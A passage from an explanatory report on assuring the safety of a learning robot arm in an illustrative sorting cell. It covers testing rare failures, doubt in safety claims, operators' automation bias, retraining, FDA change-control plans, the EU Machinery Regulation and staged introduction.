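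The saving applies only to failures that the maker knew where to look for. The other 5,000 runs were in normal light, and if the network missed no hands in them, they support a bound of only one miss in about 1,700, far above the target. An unexpected weakness in normal light, such as failing to detect a hand when a tattoo breaks up its outline, could go undetected. And if dim light is ten times as common as the factory's records suggest, the estimate for dim light is ten times too low. Salako and Muhammad note that methods for speeding up the simulation of rare events typically need validated simulation models, so they make simulation faster but no more trustworthy.

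### When the argument is wrong

A test can go perfectly and still support a false conclusion if the argument around it has a flaw. The maker may have overlooked a hazard, or the operators may wear gloves that nobody tested. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as cases in which a safety assessment turned out to be badly wrong. They propose including that possibility in the estimate of risk:

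risk ≤ (chance that the claim is true × claimed risk) + (chance that it is false × worst risk if it is false)

In one example, an assessor is 99% sure that a system's risk is one accident in a billion uses. If that claim is false, the risk is at most one in 1,000. The overall risk could therefore be as high as about one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the claimed risk. Almost all of it comes from the 1% chance that the claim is false. Reducing the claimed risk further would barely change this figure, so effort is better spent checking the argument for the claim.

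The effect on the sorting cell is just as large. If confidence in the claim of 1 × 10⁻⁸ injuries per hour is 99%, and the rate would be 0.003 per hour if the vision component missed every hand, the formula gives 3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, or 3,000 times the limit. This is the worst case, because a flawed argument would rarely mean that the component detects no hands at all, but the maker has to show that.

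One way to do so is with a fallback claim, a weaker claim that would still hold if the main one failed. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2025), in *Doubt in Safety Claims is Inevitable*, find that evidence for even a modest level of safety can improve the estimate during early operation. If the maker can show that the component misses at most one hand in 2,000 even if the main claim is wrong, the result for the cell falls from 3 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.5 × 10⁻⁸, which is 2.5 times the limit instead of 3,000 times. The fallback must not share the flaw in the main claim. An older test with the same gloves would be useless if the gloves were the problem, but a mechanical limit on the arm's force could still support the fallback because it does not depend on the camera. Strigini (2025), in the workshop slides *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, observes that safety analyses often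 already contain material for such claims, and that this material would be superfluous if the main claim were certain.

Accident-free operation also reduces the doubt, though slowly. An assessor who is 80% confident that the risk is one in 100,000 per use needs to see about 1,000 uses without an accident before accepting even an upper bound of one in 10,000. Introducing a new system in small numbers limits the harm in the meantime, but the first operators bear the most uncertain risk, and the factory should tell them this.

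Overlooked hazards are harder to deal with. The cell's risk budget reserves a fifth of the limit for hazards nobody has listed, and no number of hand entries can show whether that is enough. Burton and McDermid point out that when a model lacks something relevant, the remedy has to come from outside the system. For the cell, that might mean accident reports from other factories, or an outside engineer assigned to find what the maker overlooked.

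Bloomfield and Rushby build this kind of challenge into their method, Assurance 2.0. They want each step of a safety case to follow deductively from the claims below it, with any extra assumption written out. If the maker argues that the cell is safe because each hazard is under control, a side-claim must state that the list of hazards is complete. They also separate a measurement from the claim it is meant to support. A maker who has measured that the network detected 900,000 hands in its recordings needs a further argument, about how those recordings compare with the belt, to claim that the network will miss fewer than one hand in 300,000 there.

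Reviewers then look for defeaters, which are reasons a step might fail. The case is good enough when they have examined every credible doubt and are confident that no remaining doubt could change the decision. This is a high standard for a neural network because Bloomfield and Rushby expect near-complete understanding of how a system works. They treat machine learning in separate papers.

Their method assesses logic, probability, objections and remaining risks separately. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) puts more weight on a single probability that the top claim is true, because a decision-maker who reads that a risk is acceptable will want to know how sure the developer is. That probability is hard to estimate. If an argument has 20 independent steps and an expert is 99% sure of each, the argument has an 82% chance of being right, but the 99% is a judgement and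 the steps are rarely independent. A single figure also doesn't show which doubt the developer should work on. *Propagating Knowledge Strength Through Assurance Arguments using Three-Valued Logic* (Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues, 2025) uses three-valued logic to assess confidence in claims.

A rough probability is still better than none, as long as nobody mistakes it for a measurement. Without a probability, readers tend to treat the claimed risk as certain, and the calculation by Bishop and colleagues shows how misleading that can be. The safety case should give the probability together with the list of doubts behind it.

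### Thresholds too strict to test

The cell should have a limit on irreversible injuries even though nobody can test it directly, because how much safety people need doesn't depend on how much engineers can measure. Littlewood and Strigini defend a similar limit for aircraft, one critical failure in a billion hours. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, that limit still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. Although the limit sounds absurd, it is reasonable because each aircraft has many critical systems.

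A strict threshold can still be used to reject unsafe designs even if nobody can prove that a design meets it, because showing that a design fails takes much less testing. If the vision component misses three hands in its first 100,000 entries, the maker can stop the test, because a component at the limit would miss at least that many in only about one test in 200. The existing component, which misses one hand in 2,000, would probably fail within a day or two of testing at a few belts.

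If the available tests can't confirm that the limit is met, it is better to change the design. Loosening the limit until the tests can confirm it would be a mistake, because the limit would then depend on the maker's testing budget. With the padded gripper, for example, the permitted miss rate would be one in 30,000, which the maker could verify with 90,000 entries, or 3,000 hours. The maker would also need evidence about the padding, but could gather much of it in a laboratory with a press and a force sensor.

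Some systems will remain impossible to verify in this way. For software, aviation requires development methods that become stricter as the possible harm grows, rather than a failure rate. Ashmore (2014), of Britain's defence research laboratory, thinks in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that standards are unlikely to demand such rates, because quantification is not practical in every case. But he warns that developers who merely follow a standard may then miss chances to reduce risk where they could have measured it. Much of the measuring is practical for the sorting cell. If its maker has tested only 90,000 entries without a miss and has not padded the gripper, it can claim a miss rate no better than one in 30,000. The arm then has to stay behind its fence, under the rule that insufficient evidence counts as a failure.

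## How does the human partner change the risk?

The limit on missed hands in the sorting cell is based on the assumption that when the vision component misses a hand, the operator pulls it back in time in nine cases out of ten. Tests of the component can't confirm this rate because it depends on how operators behave, which may change as they get used to the arm.

The operator has three roles in the cell, and each affects a different part of the calculation. All figures for the cell are again illustrative.

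| Role | What it affects | How the risk can rise |
|---|---|---|
| The person who can be hurt | Hand entries per hour, and the chance that contact causes an irreversible injury | Entries go from 30 to 60 an hour, which doubles the risk |
| The person who catches errors | The chance that the operator does not avoid contact | The operator fails to pull back in 2 cases out of 10 instead of 1, which doubles the risk |
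| The person the system learns from | Whatever the learned behaviour changes | The arm learns to work closer to the operator and entries go from 30 to 40 an hour, which adds a third |

The human partner's role as teacher is the easiest to overlook. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people's feedback reflects their safety. In virtual reality, 44 people sorted crates by colour while a robot brought new ones, and they rated whether it kept enough distance. Some gave ratings whenever they wanted, while others had to give one after every third crate.

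The prompted ratings were 93% positive, compared with 78% for the voluntary ones, and they reflected how safe people felt much less accurately. The question may partly explain this, since the robot always stopped before a collision, so its distance was always technically sufficient. Even so, a robot that learned from the prompted ratings would overestimate how many people liked its distance. In the sorting cell, an operator who stops watching the arm also stops correcting it, so the same lapse of attention lets more errors through and leaves the arm with fewer corrections to learn from.

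### How often people catch a machine's errors

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. Complacency is closely related. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey used "complacency" for the tendency to rely on automation and "bias" for adopting its advice without checking. The review explained both by how people divide their attention.

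*Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, when people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, when they miss a problem the machine did not flag. An operator makes the first kind of error by reaching in because a green lamp wrongly shows that the arm has stopped, and the second by failing to notice that the arm is still coming because it has always stopped before. The pull-back assumption is mostly about errors of omission, but many experiments measure only errors of commission. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) acknowledges this limitation in its own design.

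*Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) reports the closest experiment to the sorting cell. In it, 42 students looked for defects in 320 images of circuit boards. Half worked alone, and the other half received boards that a robot arm had supposedly inspected and marked. The robot's marks were perfect for the first three-quarters of the session, but in the last quarter it missed five defects. Students working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five, while students working after the robot found 3.3. The students working after the robot therefore missed about twice as many, 34% compared with 16%.

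Both groups uncovered almost all of every board and took their time, so a supervisor would have seen nothing wrong. The students working with the robot probably looked at the same places with less attention. The robot and student together may still have missed fewer defects than a student alone, because the robot had marked 91 of the 96. But a safety case has to use the share of the machine's errors that people catch, and that share fell.

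Medical studies give larger samples of decisions, mostly about errors of commission, in which people act on wrong AI advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions, see an AI's answer with its sources, and then change their own answer if they wished. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 48 cases the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong, and the physician kept the right answer in 31 of them. When a cited source seemed to support the AI's wrong answer, physicians kept the right answer in only 8 of 23 cases.

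Training in AI did not prevent over-reliance on it in a 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Those offered error-free advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, while those whose advice contained planted errors in three of six cases scored 73.3%. Some of that gap may come from lacking good advice in those three cases rather than from following bad advice. The trial can't separate the two effects because it had no group that worked without AI.

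Other results are more encouraging. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four that did not had experts doing tasks that fitted their work, whereas many of the nine used online participants with no stake in the outcome. An operator who could be injured has more reason to pay attention than those participants did. In *Error recovery in wearable robotic Co-Grasping*, people wearing a robot that helped them grip objects recovered from most of its mistakes. They had a hand on the object, though, whereas the operator at the belt may get no warning until the arm is close.

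Across many kinds of task, people working with AI do better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two does better alone. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) updated their 2024 meta-analysis, in which most of the systems studied were not generative AI. The update covers only generative AI.

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Results pooled | 370 | 1,955 |
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
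| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The differences are measured in standard deviations. The last figure for 2026 comes from only 171 results, and its confidence interval runs from −0.52 to −0.18, so it does not show that the losses have grown. In the newer analysis, combinations also did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task. This is a correlation, but it suggests giving the operator separate work instead of having them watch the arm. The average also covers writing, diagnosis and many other tasks, and it does not measure how often people catch rare failures.

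### When the machine rarely fails

Suppose that operators work for a year without an incident, come to trust the arm and watch the castings instead. When the vision component misses a hand, they now fail to pull back in half the cases instead of a tenth. If the component misses exactly the permitted share of hands, the injury rate from missed hands becomes:

30 entries per hour × 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ missed × 0.5 not avoided × 0.001 irreversible = 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour

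The risk from missed hands is now 5 × 10⁻⁸, which is five times its allotted share and equal to the limit for the whole cell. If the other hazards contribute the 4 × 10⁻⁸ allotted to them, the total is 9 × 10⁻⁸, almost twice the limit. The vision component has not changed and would pass the same test again. To bring the risk back within its share, the component could miss only one hand in 1.5 million, and the maker would need 4.5 million entries without a miss to show this, instead of 900,000.

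A rise to 0.5 is a pessimistic assumption. But even if the operators' lapses only doubled, as the missed defects did in the circuit-board experiment, the rate would be 2 × 10⁻⁸, which is double the allotted share.

Better components may themselves cause this change. At 60,000 entries a year, an operator working with the existing component, which misses one hand in 2,000, encounters about 30 missed hands a year and has good reason to watch the arm. With a component that just meets the requirement, the operator encounters one every five years. By then the operator has had no practice with missed hands and expects the arm to stop.

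There is some evidence that people check a partner's work less carefully when the partner is more reliable. According to *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, earlier studies found that people did not reduce their effort when checking the work of a moderately reliable partner, and that a poor partner could make them try harder. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a better AI read applications less carefully, and judged them less accurately, than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one.

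The maker still has reason to use the better component. If the worse component misses 30 hands a year and the operator fails to pull back one time in ten, the operator suffers three contacts a year. If the better component misses one hand every five years and the operator fails to pull back half the time, the operator suffers one contact every ten years. Contacts fall 30-fold, rather than the 150-fold that the component's test results suggest.

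Complacency can raise the risk from missed hands at most tenfold, because the chance that the operator does not pull back starts at 0.1 and cannot exceed 1. So if a new component misses less than a tenth as many hands as the old one, this risk falls however inattentive the operator becomes, as long as the number of entries and the force of the arm stay the same.

### Putting a number on people

Human reliability analysis estimates how often people fail at a task. One common approach starts with a basic error probability and multiplies it by a factor for each bad condition. An analyst might start with a 0.02 probability that a person fails to pull back, double it for dim light and multiply it by 2.5 for a demanding task, which gives 0.1.

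Another approach compares the time people need to react with the time they have. *A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements* (1987) divides a reaction to a robot into perceiving the movement, deciding what to do and moving. Suppose a robot arm reaches the operator's hand 0.6 seconds after the operator could first see that it won't stop. If operators' reaction times are normally distributed, with a mean of 0.4 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.15 seconds, about 9% of operators are too slow. If a distraction adds 0.2 seconds, half are too slow. A delay too short to notice could therefore account for the whole rise from about 0.1 to 0.5.

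Measured times depend heavily on what the experimenters included. Collins (1989), in *Experimental Evaluation of Emergency Stop Buttons on Hand-Held Teach Pendants*, found that the hand took 0.11 to 0.17 seconds to reach a stop button on a handheld robot controller. Timing started only after the person had noticed the error. The participants were twelve men aged between 20 and 30 who knew that the robot would malfunction.

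People react much more slowly when they first have to recognise that something is wrong. In *Mirror Eyes* (2025), 33 people took about 5 seconds on average to say "stop" after a robot began a wrong action, and the fastest took 2.4 seconds. They had to work out the robot's intention, which is harder than seeing an arm approach. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), an operator stopped failing attempts about two seconds after they went wrong. An arm moving at 1 metre per second travels two metres in that time, so a stop button does little to protect a hand already in its path. It is more useful against slow problems, such as castings piling up at the end of the belt.

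Beauchamp (1989), in *A study of human performance*, measured how far a robot moved before nine people reacted to an unexpected motion. The distance was greater when the robot was faster, when the person's own task was more demanding, and when the motion began at the edge of vision. It was also greater at 10 lux, but the light level made no difference above 100 lux. The maker therefore has to measure reactions both in normal light and in the dim light in which the camera misses most hands.

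The multiplication method can give probabilities above 1. If the analyst also triples the 0.1 for a new employee and quadruples it for fatigue, the result is 1.2. The multipliers may also come from work that has little in common with avoiding a robot arm.

Defenders can reply that the maker doesn't have to borrow numbers, because this factor is easier to test than the miss rate. If 100 operators each face one unexpected failure in virtual reality and four don't pull back in time, the maker can claim with 95% confidence that operators react too late less than about 9% of the time. This test takes 100 trials, compared with 900,000 for the miss rate.

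It is hard to make the failure unexpected. In *LiHRA*, Plahl, Katranis and colleagues (2025) staged collisions with an inattentive person because existing recordings contained few useful ones. Their actor tried to treat each collision as an accident, but knew it was coming. In a virtual cell, the maker can let people work for hours before the arm fails, but should count only the first failure each person meets, since everyone is alert after that. A few hours of smooth work still can't reproduce a year of it, and people may react differently to an arm that can't hurt them. The safety case should therefore give the estimate as a range, which should include 0.5 unless the maker has evidence against it.

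### Operators who are not average

An average of 0.1 can mean that ten operators each fail to pull back in 10% of cases, or that nine fail in 5% and one fails in 55%. At the permitted miss rate, missed hands alone then expose that one operator to 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ irreversible injuries per hour. This is above the limit for all hazards together, even though the average across the ten is on target.

The operator at 55% could be a new employee, at the end of a double shift, or working with a stiff shoulder, and not be doing anything wrong. Likewise, a short operator may have to lean over the belt to reach the far side. This brings the face towards the arm, so the contact limits for the hand are no longer the relevant ones.

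The human partner's experience usually reduces the risk, but not enough to rely on. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. After ten correct suggestions, 12 of the next 40 were wrong, a far higher error rate than a useful product would have.

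Experience may even delay a person's reaction to a robot. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), novices supervising a mobile robot stepped in at clear signs, such as the robot stopping, while experts gave it more time to recover on its own. Waiting makes sense when a robot is stuck in a corridor but could be dangerous when a robot arm is closing on a hand.

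Designing the system for the slowest person who may work with it is better than restricting its use to people who react quickly enough. Such a restriction would exclude some disabled workers from the job, possibly unlawfully, and would not deal with fatigue, which affects everyone. Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, had to design this way for a robot that holds up patients with reduced upper-body strength during breast scans. They traced many hazards to bad timing, premature actions and misread signals, without any part failing. The robot moves only when the system has verified the patient's posture and the radiographer has approved, and the patient or the radiographer can stop it by voice.

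### Harm without a collision

People working beside a robot arm can also be injured without it touching them. An operator who repeats the same reach all day may strain a shoulder. If a doctor treats the strain, it counts towards the threshold of one treated injury per 100,000 hours, but it doesn't happen at a single moment that a distance check or a camera could record.

Leaving out strain could make the improved cell look safer than hand sorting when it is more dangerous. Suppose the cell causes 0.9 treated injuries per 100,000 hours and hand sorting causes 1.2, not counting strain. If strain adds 2 at the cell, where the arm sets the pace, and 1 in hand sorting, where people varied their movements, the totals are 2.9 for the cell and 2.2 for hand sorting.

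Stress is harder to quantify. In *relationship between acceptance of collaborative robots and stress* (2024), 25 people assembled parts with a robot at two speeds. They believed they could be more productive at the higher speed but also reported a higher workload. Haney, Ammons and Choi, in *Effects of robot arm design and movement speed during human-robot interaction*, likewise found that arm speed markedly affected what 56 people reported in virtual reality. Short experiments like these can't show whether anyone would fall ill.

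An injury rate does not capture stress that never leads to treatment, so the maker needs a separate limit, perhaps on a workload score that operators report regularly. Workload also affects the collision risk, because a more demanding task slowed reactions in Beauchamp's experiment. A slower belt may therefore reduce both the operator's stress and the risk of a collision with the operator's hand.

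### When the operator's reaction may count as protection

A safety case can reasonably count human intervention as a protective measure if it meets four conditions:

- The slowest people it covers have enough time to notice the error and get out of the way.
- They can notice it without relying on the component that has failed.
- The maker has measured how often people like them catch unannounced failures after long periods without one.
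- Somebody checks during use that they still do, and slows or stops the arm if they don't.

For the last condition, behaviour is a better guide than a questionnaire. In *More Than a Feeling*, people let a robot come within 0.35 metres on the first trial and 0.19 metres on the second, but these distances were not significantly related to the trust they reported. *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability* (2026) proposes measuring how much attention a person pays to the moving end of the arm and how far the person moves from the starting position. Either measure could show the maker that the 0.1 is out of date. Operators may reasonably object to a camera that tracks their gaze all day, so the factory should agree with them on what the camera records and who sees the recordings.

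Stopping or correcting the arm must also be easy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. An operator who has to put down a casting and walk to a button will probably let small errors pass.

The sorting cell does not meet these conditions yet, because its 0.1 is an unmeasured assumption. The maker should therefore also calculate the risk with no credit for the operator, by setting the chance of not avoiding contact to 1. The vision component may then miss only one hand in 3 million. Demonstrating this would take 9 million entries without a miss. With the padded gripper, the requirement returns to one in 300,000. The padding then replaces the operator's reflexes in the calculation, and its effect does not depend on how tired the operator is.

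## Does a threshold still hold when the system keeps learning?

The evidence for the sorting cell applies to one version of its software, doing one task in known surroundings. But the sorting classifier learns during every shift, and the maker may want to retrain the vision component each month. A safety case that was sound in March may then no longer describe the machine in use in April. The limit on injuries can still be right, because evidence and limits go out of date for different reasons. The figures for the cell are again illustrative.

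| What changes | In the sorting cell | Effect on the evidence | Effect on the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's parameters | The maker retrains the vision component | The measured miss rate belongs to the old version | None |
| The surroundings | The factory buys grey gloves | The tests no longer match the belt | None |
| The task | The arm learns to sort glass jars | Contact does more damage than the case assumed | Perhaps a new harm to limit, or a new comparison |
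| The reasons for the threshold | A safer way of sorting by hand becomes common | None | A stricter limit |

Learning normally affects only the evidence that the system meets its threshold. The maker justified the threshold of one treated injury per 100,000 hours by comparing it with hand sorting, and changing a network's parameters doesn't change how often hand sorting injures people.

This claim is harder to defend when the system learns new tasks. Suppose the arm learns to sort glass jars, and contact now causes an irreversible injury in one case in 100 instead of one in 1,000. The limit on irreversible injuries can stay the same, but the vision component must now miss no more than one hand in 3 million, so the old tests are no longer enough. If the arm learns to sort damaged batteries, a fire could hurt people elsewhere in the building, whom the threshold doesn't count, so the maker has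 to add a limit for them.

The acceptable level of risk can also change for reasons unrelated to the robot's learning. It is higher when the alternative is more dangerous. If sorting clinical waste by hand causes 8 treated injuries per 100,000 hours, mostly from needles, a robot cell that causes 3 would be a large improvement, even though it would exceed the limit for castings.

The claim therefore holds while the system learns to do the same task differently. For a new task, a person has to make a new decision about harms, people and comparisons before the arm starts. Burton and McDermid are stricter about open and changing environments, where they would not consider using a system for safety-related tasks if it can adapt its own goals.

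### Five thousand hands a month

A cell with one full-time operator sees about 5,000 hand entries between monthly updates. By the zero-failure rule, 5,000 entries without a miss support a bound of only 3 ÷ 5,000, or 6 × 10⁻⁴, which is 180 times the target of 3.3 × 10⁻⁶. Even the existing component, which misses one hand in 2,000, has about an 8% chance of no misses in such a month. Collecting the required 900,000 entries would take 15 years, during which the maker would release 180 versions.

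Pooling data from several cells builds up evidence faster. The factory with 50 cells has 500,000 entries a month and reaches 900,000 in about eight weeks. But a monthly update would still replace each version before its evidence was complete. Pooling also requires the cells to run the same version. If each cell learns from its own operator, the factory has 50 different networks, each with only 10,000 entries a month.

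The old version's record doesn't automatically carry over to the new one, because a network can lose old skills while it learns new ones. Training on thousands of pictures of orange gloves might make it worse at detecting bare hands. Field data alone therefore can't re-establish the claim for each monthly version. The maker has to change less or get its evidence another way.

### Freezing the safety function

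The simplest solution is to freeze the vision component and let only the sorting classifier learn. The test of 900,000 entries then stays valid as long as the camera records the same kinds of scene.

That condition can fail even if nobody changes the vision component, because the classifier influences where the arm goes. The classifier might learn a sorting order that often puts the arm between the camera and the operator's hand. It might also leave more castings for the operator to straighten, which raises the number of hand entries. A frozen vision component that can't detect a new glove will also keep missing it until the maker tests and installs a replacement.

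The maker can deal with the first two problems by limiting what the classifier may change. For example, the arm could choose any path on the far half of the belt at up to 0.5 metres per second, while a controller with no learned parts enforces both limits. The maker would assess the whole range in advance, not only the fastest speed and the path closest to the operator, because the most dangerous combination may lie in between, for example at a moderate speed that makes operators stop watching.

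This method suits movement, which engineers can measure and limit. It works badly for perception, because nobody can specify a range of network parameters within which the network will detect hands.

### Approving changes in advance

Manufacturers normally need authorisation from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they make a significant change to a medical device. Those that retrain their software often could have to apply repeatedly. A law passed in 2022 therefore lets the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device, and changes that follow the plan need no new application.

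FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the current guidance on these plans for AI. A plan describes the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and installing them, and their expected benefits and risks. According to the trade publication Healthcare Dive, the agency has authorised plans through all three of its main routes to market.

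The December 2024 edition of the guidance gives the details. FDA recommends that a plan contain only a limited number of specific changes, each linked to its own test with acceptance criteria set in advance. The test data should be independent of the training data and generally come from different sites. The changes must also keep the device within its intended use. For the sorting cell, a plan might read:

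- **Change:** the maker may retrain the vision component on new images of hands and gloves, with the same camera, task and belt speed.
- **Test:** the new version must detect all of 900,000 hands recorded at factories that supplied no training images.
- **Failure:** the old version stays in use.

If a manufacturer installs a version that has failed its criteria, the agency treats this as a deviation from the plan, and the manufacturer generally may not legally sell the device after that. Changing the plan generally requires a new application, so a manufacturer can't quietly loosen a criterion after a bad result. The maker of the sorting cell should copy this rule above all, with an outside assessor in the agency's place.

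FDA will also consider plans for software that updates itself without human review, and suggests that manufacturers set boundaries on such updates. If devices at different sites will learn different things, the plan should describe the local conditions that justify this. FDA expects manufacturers to tell users about updates. Operators at the belt need the same information, because their expectations of the arm are based on the old version.

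A plan makes the decision happen earlier but does not reduce the evidence each version needs. If the maker had set the test at 5,000 hands instead of 900,000, nearly every version would have passed and still complied with the plan.

### Is the new version any worse?

The maker can collect much of the evidence without exposing anyone to the new version's mistakes by running the new network in the background at working belts while the old one still controls the brakes. A separate sensor has to record when a hand is really there. With 50 cells this takes eight weeks, so the maker could release a tested version every three months. Retraining less often is probably the easiest solution, and a hand detector loses little by it because hands look much the same from month to month.

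Replaying stored recordings is faster still, because a computer can work through 900,000 of them in hours or days. But the recordings become outdated as gloves and lighting change, and repeated use makes passing easier. A component exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing. If the maker submits 12 such versions in a year and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 46%. An outside laboratory should therefore hold the recordings, report only whether a version passed, count the attempts and regularly replace old recordings with new ones.

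Engineers also run regression tests, which check whether an update has made anything worse. These work best on difficult cases. If the old version misses 100 of 10,000 recorded hands in dim light and the new one misses 150, the maker can reject the update the same day, because chance would rarely produce such a gap. Equal results in dim light would not show that the new version is as good in normal light, where a component that meets the target would probably miss none of 10,000 hands.

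Small losses can also add up. If each monthly version may have a miss rate up to 10% higher than the one before, the rate can triple in a year without any version failing the comparison. The maker should always compare a new version with the one that the outside assessor originally accepted. FDA has a similar safeguard in one of its routes to market. When a manufacturer justifies a new device by its similarity to an older one that has a change plan, FDA compares the new device with the older one as it was before any changes under that plan.

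### Watching the cell at work

No test before release covers everything that will happen at the belt, so the maker also needs to detect problems during use. One method is a run-time monitor, a separate system that watches the main one and slows or stops it when the risk seems too high. Burton and McDermid point out that if engineers can describe the dangerous conditions well enough to program a monitor, they could have built the main system to cope with them. A monitor therefore helps with surprises only if it uses different information or a different model from the main system. In the cell, for example, an electrical sensor on the gripper could detect a nearby hand whatever the colour of its glove.

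People keep reassessing a dynamic assurance case while the system is in use. This checks whether the safety case is still right, which a monitor that reacts to danger at the belt doesn't do. Lee and colleagues propose linking the case's claims to live measurements. For example, the sorting cell's case is based on 30 hand entries an hour, and a counter can check this. If the count rises to 40, the permitted miss rate falls from one in 300,000 to one in 400,000, and the case should show that its old evidence is no longer enough. A computer can do this calculation, but a person should decide whether the arm keeps running in the meantime.

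Lee and colleagues also warn that a supplier may update an AI model outside the system owner's control. A maker that buys its vision component from a supplier should therefore have a contract that forbids unannounced updates.

Burton and McDermid divide operational risk indicators into four groups. The examples, triggers and responses here are for the sorting cell:

| What the indicator describes | Example | Trigger | Response |
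|---|---|---|---|
| Surroundings | Hand entries in gloves that the tests did not include | 1 in 1,000 | Remove the gloves or test them |
| People working with the system | Stops that operators make by hand | Twice the usual number in a week | Slow the arm and interview the operators |
| The technical system | Hands that the network detects late | 250 a month across 50 cells | Return to the previous version |
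| The assurance case | Age of the last test of operators' reactions | 12 months | Repeat the test |

A trigger has to come well before the threshold, because people need time to act. If the risk grows by 10% a month, a trigger at 80% of the threshold gives them about two months before the cell reaches the threshold.

Indicators of harm that has already happened are usually too slow. At half the permitted miss rate, the 50 cells together would miss fewer than one hand a month. Late detections are more useful because they are more common. If the accepted version produces about 200 a month, a count of 250 would rarely be due to chance, so a 25% increase shows up within a month. The factory would need about 20 years of data to detect a 25% increase in missed hands as reliably.

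This works only if late detections and missed hands increase together. A new glove that the network never detects would produce no late detections, so the table has a separate indicator for gloves. Burton and McDermid acknowledge that engineers may find some early indicators only by studying past behaviour. They also want a way to tell real deterioration from temporary effects, such as a week of low winter sun. The factory can slow the arm first and then investigate the cause.

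### What the Machinery Regulation requires

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), which applies from January 2027, sets several rules for machines with "self-evolving behaviour". Manufacturers must include in their risk assessment the hazards they can foresee from the machine's intended evolution. The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space. For example, a robot arm that taught itself to sort batteries would break this rule if that was outside its defined task, even if it sorted them well. People must also be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.

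The regulation also bans changes to settings or rules, whether the machine or its operators generate them, if these could lead to a hazardous situation. The ban explicitly covers the learning phase. Read literally, it might rule out all learning in the vision component during use, since any change to the network could make it miss a hand. A more workable reading would allow changes within a range the manufacturer has shown to be safe, but the regulation gives no probability threshold for what "could" happen.

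Control systems must log each version of safety software installed after the sale and keep that record for five years. For self-evolving machines, data on the safety system's decisions must be available for one year. An authority investigating a three-year pattern of injuries could therefore see which versions were running but might not have data on all the system's decisions. Both sets of records are only for demonstrating conformity when an authority asks, so the maker should plan separate records for its risk indicators.

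The regulation requires outside assessment of machine-learning systems that provide safety functions and have fully or partially self-evolving behaviour, but its definitions do not explain "self-evolving". The recitals, the introductory part of the law, exclude software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and only carries out programmed functions. A vision component that learns at the belt clearly needs the assessment. It is less clear whether a component needs it if the maker retrains it at its own office and sends out a new version each month, although both components could change equally over a year.

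A modification after the sale can require a new assessment only if it is "substantial", meaning that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, it creates a hazard or increases a risk, and it requires certain new protective measures. Monthly retraining that the manufacturer has planned is therefore not substantial, even if one version turns out worse. Under the recitals, the original risk assessment should cover foreseen software updates. This resembles FDA's approach, except that these provisions do not require acceptance criteria for each update, so the manufacturer has to add them.

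### Introducing the system in stages

Some effects of learning will appear only when people work with the system. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel argues that society should treat the introduction of such technologies as a social experiment. As van Lier and colleagues describe this view, the experiment should proceed in small, documented steps, put people's well-being first, and allow for changing or stopping it when the remaining risk can't be limited or justified.

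Van Lier and colleagues propose four stages for robots that keep learning:

1. **System alignment.** Developers make the robot robust and test it. They also match its appearance to its abilities, for example by removing eyes that cannot see.
2. **Context alignment.** Experts on the intended workplace list what could go wrong there. They can accept the robot, reject it, or require changes to the robot or the workplace.
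3. **Normative alignment.** An organisation such as a factory or hospital introduces the robot gradually, removes unwanted learned behaviour and sets boundaries on what the robot may learn.
4. **Individual alignment.** Private users get the robot, which may learn only within those boundaries.

The sorting cell would stop at the third stage. A new version might run at one belt for a month, then at five, then at all 50.

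One objection to introducing the software in stages is that it exposes people to a risk in order to measure it. Patients in a drug trial can usually refuse and may benefit from the drug, while an operator may have little choice and gain nothing from the new software. Defenders can reply that every new machine has first users, and that without stages there would be more of them, with less supervision.

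That reply is right about limiting harm but weaker on measurement. Suppose a new version causes 10 treated injuries per 100,000 hours, ten times the limit. One cell runs for about 333 hours a month, so the chance of an injury there is about 3%. Across 50 cells, the factory could expect one or two injuries a month. Starting with one cell therefore avoids nearly all the harm in the first month, but there is a 97% chance that no injury occurs in the trial and the factory extends the bad version to more belts.

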